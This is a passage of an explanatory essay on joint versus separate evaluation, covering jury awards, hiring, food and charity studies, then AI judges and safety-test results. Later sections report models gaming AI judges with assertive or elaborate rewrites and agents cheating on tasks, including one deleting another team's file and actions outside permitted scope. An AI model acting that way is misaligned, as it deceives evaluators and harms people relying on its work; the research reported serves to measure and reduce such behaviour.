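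They advise against showing juries a few cases of other kinds, because any small selection would be arbitrary and whoever picked the cases could push the award up or down. They see more promise in giving judges more power to raise or lower awards, as long as judges must compare them with awards for different harms. A more radical option is a government schedule of penalties. They also suggest that the White House budget office publish and review the whole pattern of fines, that Congress set up subcommittees for this purpose, or that Congress create a commission like the one that writes federal sentencing guidelines.

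Sunstein and colleagues do not commit to any one reform of punitive damages. They warn that biased judges or well-organized lobbies could produce penalties that are consistent but unjust. They also admit that people may have no consistent ranking of harms for a court to discover.

Their case for comparison relies on the belief that most people would trust their judgments more after seeing a wider range of cases. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The experiment shows that awards made separately can conflict with the judgments people make when comparing cases, but not what the right award would be.

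### Choosing whom to hire

Hiring is a clearer test because an employer can find out how well a person performs. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012) had 180 American students act as employees and do two rounds of a task, either adding sets of five two-digit numbers or finding words in a grid of letters. The 554 participants who acted as employers included some who had been employees in the other task.

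Each employer saw either one candidate or a man and a woman together. Employers knew each candidate's gender and first-round score, and that the average score was 10. Every candidate had scored 9 or 10, and in each pair one had scored 9 and the other 10. Employers could hire a candidate they saw or take someone at random from the pool, and they earned $1 for every correct answer their employee gave in the second round. First-round scores predicted second-round scores in both tasks, but gender did not.

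These are the shares of employers who hired two of the candidates for the math task:

| Candidate | Separate evaluation | Joint evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Man who scored 9 | 65% | 3% |
| Woman who scored 10 | 44% | 57% |

If employers chose at random, each candidate would have a 50% chance of being hired in separate evaluation and a 33% chance in joint evaluation, where employers had three options. Across both tasks, employers who saw one candidate hired 66% of those who fit the stereotype (men for math, women for words). Employers who saw two candidates hired the one who fit the stereotype 32% of the time and the other 31% of the time.

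In a smaller experiment, Bohnet and colleagues told employers the score that would determine their pay. These employers hired men and women at about the same rates, even though they saw one candidate at a time. The bias in the main experiment therefore seems to come from expectations about how men and women would perform, rather than from a dislike of hiring women for math or men for word puzzles.

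Evaluability is one explanation. An employer who sees a score of 9 alone may struggle to judge how much one point below average matters and fall back on the stereotype. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that comparison also makes people think more carefully, or that a second candidate gives them information that can correct a stereotype.

The evidence that comparison makes employers pay more attention to scores is stronger than the evidence that it makes them pay less attention to gender. When Bohnet and colleagues included both effects in one analysis, only the effect on scores remained statistically significant. The two candidates never had the same score, so the experiment cannot show whether comparison removes bias between equally good candidates.

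There appears to be no direct replication, but there is now evidence from real careers. *Evaluating multiple candidates simultaneously reduces racial disparities in promotion and tenure* (2026) examined 1,804 decisions at six universities, 906 with joint evaluation and 898 with separate evaluation. Black and Hispanic faculty received on average 9% fewer negative votes from their departments in joint evaluation, after adjustments for research productivity, rank, discipline and other factors. The researchers calculate that this made promotion 16.2% more likely for them.

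This was a natural experiment without random assignment, so the two sets of decisions may differ in ways that the adjustments missed. It also concerns race, while the laboratory study concerned gender. Still, it suggests that the benefit of comparison extends beyond students and word puzzles. Of 289 professors who had served on promotion and tenure committees, only 17% expected joint evaluation to help minority candidates, while 43% expected separate evaluation to help them.

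### What people want and what they think they should want

In 1998, Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni proposed a different explanation for joint-separate reversals. On their account, people who judge one option on its own tend to follow their emotions and do what they want. When they compare options, they notice a conflict between what they want and what they think they should do, and they tend to choose what they think they should.

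This explanation fits the dispute between neighbors. A person who sees only the unequal settlement resents getting less than the neighbor, while a person who sees both settlements notices that acting on that resentment would cost $100. It could also explain the hiring results, if employers believe they should judge people by their work. It is less helpful with the CD changers, because it isn't obvious whether a buyer should want good sound or room for 20 discs.

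Food is a useful test because many people want the tasty option but think they should eat the healthy one. *Evaluation mode affects choice of healthy and unhealthy Food* (2025) reports eight studies with 2,024 participants in total. People chose healthy food more often in joint than in separate evaluation. Both explanations predict this, since without a comparison, a food's healthiness is also harder to judge than its taste.

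When the researchers then made healthiness easier to evaluate, people in joint evaluation chose unhealthy food more often. If comparison worked by reminding people of what they should eat, it should still have favored the healthy food, because the conflict between taste and health had not changed. The studies were designed to test evaluability against the related ideas that people look for a choice they can justify and that comparison highlights their goals. They did not test the theory of Bazerman and colleagues by name, but the result is a problem for it too.

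The result also differs somewhat from what the simplest version of evaluability would predict. When Hsee told students the usual range of distortion in CD changers, most of the change was in separate evaluation, where people had lacked the information. With the food, the change was in joint evaluation, possibly because comparison did more to help people judge taste once healthiness was easy to judge.

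### Neither mode is always right

The food researchers describe the healthier choices in joint evaluation as better decisions. That is reasonable if the aim is health, but someone who mainly wants to enjoy lunch could disagree. Cass Sunstein argued more generally, in a 2018 paper quoted by Conversable Economist, that the extra information in joint evaluation does not make it the correct mode. People may ignore something important in separate evaluation because they cannot evaluate it, but in joint evaluation they may give too much weight to a difference just because it is easy to see.

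Comparison helped employers in the hiring experiment because it drew their attention to a score that predicted performance. The students who chose chocolates were misled because they focused on 10 extra grams that made no difference to their enjoyment. Before deciding whether to evaluate options together or separately, it helps to ask whether the difference that stands out in a comparison will matter later.

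Hsee advised advertisers on when to invite a comparison. Sunstein adds that sellers can manipulate buyers by choosing what to display, whether buyers see products separately or side by side. When a product is shown alone, its seller can describe a weakness with a number that means nothing to buyers. When it is shown next to a rival, the seller can point to any feature that sounds important and on which the product wins, whether or not buyers would notice the difference at home.

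Hsee and Zhang describe a man choosing between two equally expensive pairs of loudspeakers. He liked the look of one pair and thought the other ugly. A salesperson encouraged him to compare them in a soundproof room, where the ugly pair sounded slightly better, so he bought that pair. At home he had nothing to compare the sound with, but he saw the speakers every day, and he soon moved them to the basement. Hsee and Zhang advise buyers in his position to imagine living with each option on its own before they choose.

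## Yudkowsky's essay and the judging of AI risks, projects and outputs

Someone shopping for a gift compares many things, but the recipient sees only the one they get. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about rationality and the dangers of advanced AI, turned this difference into half-joking advice on how to look generous without spending much. His essay, *Evaluability (and cheap holiday shopping)*, belongs to the Sequences, a long series on how people reason and where they go wrong. In the online edition, Read the Sequences, it comes between "The Affect Heuristic", on judging things by how good or bad they feel, and "Unbounded Scales, Huge Jury Awards, and Futurism".

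The essay follows naturally from the first of these, since Yudkowsky stresses that the torn dictionary cover immediately feels bad. Most of the essay retells Hsee's studies of dictionaries, scarves and ice cream. The only other experiment it describes, by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues, is about gambles.

### A gamble that improves with a loss

Slovic and colleagues started with the older kind of preference reversal, between pricing and rating. One gamble offered a 29/36 chance of $2, and the other a 7/36 chance of $9. People priced the second higher on average ($2.11 against $1.25) but rated the first more attractive (13.2 against 7.5). The researchers suspected that the chance of winning affected the ratings more than the payoff did, so they looked for a way to make $9 feel like more.

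They solved this by adding a small loss. The new gamble had the same 7/36 chance of winning $9, but also a 29/36 chance of losing 5 cents. This makes it strictly worse, since the original pays $1.75 on average (7/36 × $9) and the loss takes away about 4 cents (29/36 × $0.05). Yet the mean attractiveness rating was 9.4 for the original and 14.9 for the version with the loss. When students chose between a gamble and a certain $2, 33% of one group chose the original gamble, while 60.8% of another group chose the one with the loss.

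Yudkowsky argues that $9 isn't very attractive on its own but looks huge next to 5 cents. The result resembles the less-is-better effect, since the worse option gets the better rating. But the choice between the gamble and $2 doesn't quite fit this explanation, because the $2 already gave everyone an amount to compare with $9. Perhaps a comparison inside the gamble has more influence than one outside it. Yudkowsky adds that the effect appears only if people don't see the two gambles side by side, which is very likely, though the essay reports no test of it.

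His shopping advice goes further beyond the data. A $400 iPod Touch was the most expensive MP3 player and a $400 Nintendo Wii the cheapest game machine, so he suggests that the iPod makes the better impression. For people who want to display their friendship rather than help the recipient, he recommends deciding how much to spend and then buying the most worthless object at that price. He interprets the Japanese custom of giving $50 melons in the same way. The scarf study supports the general idea and has replicated well, but its participants knew the range of prices in the store, while a real recipient may not know what the melon cost.

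Yudkowsky's essay mentions AI only in a joke that nobody who appreciates human intelligence would want to design a human-like AI. It draws no conclusions about AI risk or safety funding. The applications to both that follow are inferences from other people's experiments.

### Charities and safety projects

Donors often want to know a charity's overhead ratio, the share of donations that goes to administration. This ratio matters less than what the charity achieves with the money, but it is easier to judge. Everyone knows the ratio lies between 0% and 100%, while few people know how many lives a good charity saves per $1,000. Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014) tested whether this difference affects donations in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*.

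They asked 94 Americans how much they would hypothetically give to one or both of two charities. The first spent $600 of every $1,000 on administration and saved five lives with the rest. The second had a much lower overhead but saved fewer than half as many lives. Spiteri (2022), in *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?*, repeated the study with 250 people in Britain, half of whom read about charities that save animals. These were the mean donations:

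| Study | Evaluation mode | More lives, high overhead | Fewer lives, low overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caviola and colleagues | Separate | $156 | $254 |
| Caviola and colleagues | Joint | $310 | $102 |
| Spiteri, human lives | Separate | £65 | £79 |
| Spiteri, human lives | Joint | £65 | £35 |
| Spiteri, animal lives | Separate | £48 | £62 |
| Spiteri, animal lives | Joint | £59 | £41 |

In the original study, the preference was statistically significant in both modes. FORRT's *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* lists Spiteri's study as a successful replication, which is accurate for the shift between modes but overstates the evidence for the reversal. For human lives, the preference for the low-overhead charity in separate evaluation has a one-sided p-value of .045; the usual two-sided test would give about .09. For animals, neither preference was significant.

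In both studies, people who saw two charities had to divide a limited budget between them, so giving more to one could mean giving less to the other. People who saw only one charity didn't face this tradeoff. That makes the amounts in the two modes hard to compare directly, but the tradeoff doesn't explain why people favored the more effective charity when they divided the money.

In a second study of 201 people, Caviola and colleagues separated overhead from lives saved. Three charities each saved five lives but had different overheads. People saw one of these charities either alone or next to a fourth, which saved two lives with an overhead of 5%.

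| Charity | Donation in separate evaluation | Donation beside the two-life charity | Donation to the two-life charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five lives, 5% overhead | $284 | $358 | $60 |
| Five lives, 30% overhead | $192 | $294 | $143 |
| Five lives, 90% overhead | $117 | $241 | $161 |
| Two lives, 5% overhead | $316 | – | – |

The most telling comparison is between the two charities with 5% overhead. They differed only in whether they saved five people or two, so nobody had to trade overhead against lives. This difference had no reliable effect on donations when people evaluated the charities separately, but the charity that saved five received six times as much as the other when people evaluated them jointly.

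Overhead still mattered when people compared charities. The more effective charity's lead shrank as its overhead rose, and at 90% overhead it was no longer statistically significant. Caviola and colleagues conclude that people partly value low overhead for its own sake. Some participants may also have doubted that a charity with so little left over could save five people.

A similar problem seems likely in AI safety, though none of this concerned that field. A funder who reads proposals one at a time can easily judge a budget or a researcher's credentials, but will find it much harder to judge how much the project would reduce the risk from AI, and so may give that too little weight.

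Reading the proposals side by side would probably help less than it did with the charities. Caviola and colleagues told donors exactly how many lives each charity saved, and no safety project can offer a comparable figure. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* argues that it could be hard to know whether research is reducing the risk at all. Without such a figure, a comparison would draw attention to whatever numbers the proposals contain, such as salaries or published papers. A funder might do better to ask every applicant which failure the work would prevent and how likely it is to succeed, because even guesses at those answers would bear on how much the project could reduce the risk.

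### Comparing and scoring AI outputs

AI developers choose an evaluation mode whenever they judge their models' answers. In pointwise evaluation, a judge scores each answer alone, and in pairwise evaluation, the judge picks the better of two. The judge can be a person or another AI model, and developers use the results to train and rank models.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers judge AI answers to 30 realistic legal tasks, such as revising a contract clause in a client's favor. On some tasks, a lawyer scored three answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that legal experts had written for that task. On others, the lawyer compared the three possible pairs of answers. A Claude model had written the answers from prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work, so their intended order of quality did not depend on either method.

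The lawyers picked the answer intended to be better in 66.9% of comparisons. When they used rubrics, that answer got the higher score only 54.2% of the time (counting ties as half), barely above chance. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 with rubrics.

The gap was much larger when Yang and colleagues combined the judgments on each task into a ranking. The average correlation with the intended order, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Individual errors tend to cancel out in a combined ranking. There were about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels on each task. If 17 independent judges were each right two times in three, the majority would be right more than nine times in ten.

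All eight AI models that Yang and colleagues tested as judges also picked the better answer more often by comparing answers than by using the rubrics.

A rubric also tells the lawyer what to look for, so this does not test evaluation mode alone. In about three quarters of the criterion-level comparisons, answers of different intended quality received the same number of points. The rubrics may have measured qualities other than those the prompts varied. A cleaner test would have lawyers give each answer an overall score without a rubric.

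The better answers were also usually longer, so Yang and colleagues collected 300 more comparisons in which they had reversed which answer was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance is associated with length. If that share holds for all the comparisons, only about 6 of the 17 percentage points above chance would remain, close to the rubrics' 4. Always picking the longer answer might therefore have worked well too. But good legal work may need to be long, so the lawyers weren't necessarily wrong to prefer longer answers.

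Cues like length do more harm when they favor the worse answer. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, gave AI judges two sets of pairs for which people had already chosen the better answer. One set contained 1,131 judgments of ordinary pairs. The other contained 319 adversarial pairs, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks good but does not. The table gives the percentage of cases where the AI judge agreed with people:

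| AI judge | Ordinary, pointwise | Ordinary, pairwise | Adversarial, pointwise | Adversarial, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52 | 61 | 52 | 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 | 67 | 78 | 68 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 68 | 83 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 69 | 88 | 86 |

All four judges did better on ordinary pairs when they compared the two answers, but did better on adversarial pairs when they scored each answer separately. Jeong and colleagues also read the judges' explanations for 100 mistaken comparisons. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the worse answer's weaknesses but still chose it.

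Their remedy is to have the judge analyze each answer by itself before comparing the two, much as Hsee and Zhang advise buyers to imagine living with each option. On adversarial pairs, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 36% to 54% but hardly changed GPT-4o's. On ordinary pairs, it made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two answers an AI judge preferred, then had another model add superficial cues to the losing answer, making it sound more assertive, elaborate or agreeable without changing its facts. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers, but in only 9% when it scored them separately. Some of these flips may have been reasonable, because a rewrite can also make an answer clearer.

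Another of their tests avoids that problem by using formatting instructions that a program can check. When two answers both followed every instruction, the judges gave them identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases. When the same judges compared the answers, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, even though a tie was correct.

These ties may explain why the studies seem to conflict. A judge who scores answers separately often gives both the same number, missing small differences, real or superficial, that a side-by-side comparison would reveal. In the legal tasks, the obvious difference in length usually pointed to the better answer, while the adversarial pairs were built to make the worse answer look good. Jeong and colleagues found both patterns with the same judges, so the conflict probably comes more from the pairs than from the judges.

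Comparing answers is therefore riskier than scoring them separately when a model can gain by impressing the judge. Tripathi and colleagues showed this by making the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on a leaderboard more assertive. Those models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons, and less in one based on scores. Training a model on a judge's preferences could reward the same tricks.

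It is unclear how far these results apply to current AI judges, which are much stronger. For GPT-4o, the best judge that Jeong and colleagues tested, comparing adversarial pairs lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. But in Tripathi and colleagues' experiments, larger models were not consistently harder to distract. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model changed its preference more often than its 3-billion-parameter one, while the larger Qwen model changed its preference less often than the smaller one.

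### Cheating rates and AI risk

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes the share of runs in which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Few people could say from this figure alone whether the rate is good. It looks high beside the 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and very low beside the 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. The worst rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, so 4.1% is about 95% of the way from worst to best.

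That makes it easy to compare Claude with other models, but not to judge whether 4.1% is acceptable. If every model cheated a tenth as often, the ranking would be the same. Whether the rate is acceptable depends on how much damage the cheating does and how often an agent gets the chance. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. A company could tolerate that occasionally only if it had good backups. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also warns that the same rate could do more damage in stronger models, which may find ways to cheat that are more harmful and harder to notice.

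A ranking can also make small differences look more meaningful than they are. Claude Opus 5.5 also had a rate of 4.1%, and Faisal gives its confidence interval as 1.2% to 7.8%. Rates from different tests are even harder to compare. In its own cybersecurity evaluations, AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. It treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. A difference between an AISI rate and a Gray Swan rate could reflect the tests rather than the models.

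How seriously people take AI risk as a whole might also depend on whether a survey asks them to rate it alone or rank it among other threats. Sunstein and colleagues argue that people judge a problem mainly against others of its kind. If so, people might compare AI with other troublesome technologies when they see it alone, and with pandemics and nuclear war when those are on the same list. It is hard to predict whether seeing the list would make them more or less worried.

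Hsee, Sunstein and their colleagues did not ask about AI risk, so their experiments do not test this application. A good test would be to randomly assign people to rate AI risk either alone or alongside other threats, using the same scale for both groups. Comparing a survey that uses ratings with one that uses rankings would not isolate the effect of evaluation mode, because the task would also change, as it did in the 1992 study of the neighbors' dispute.
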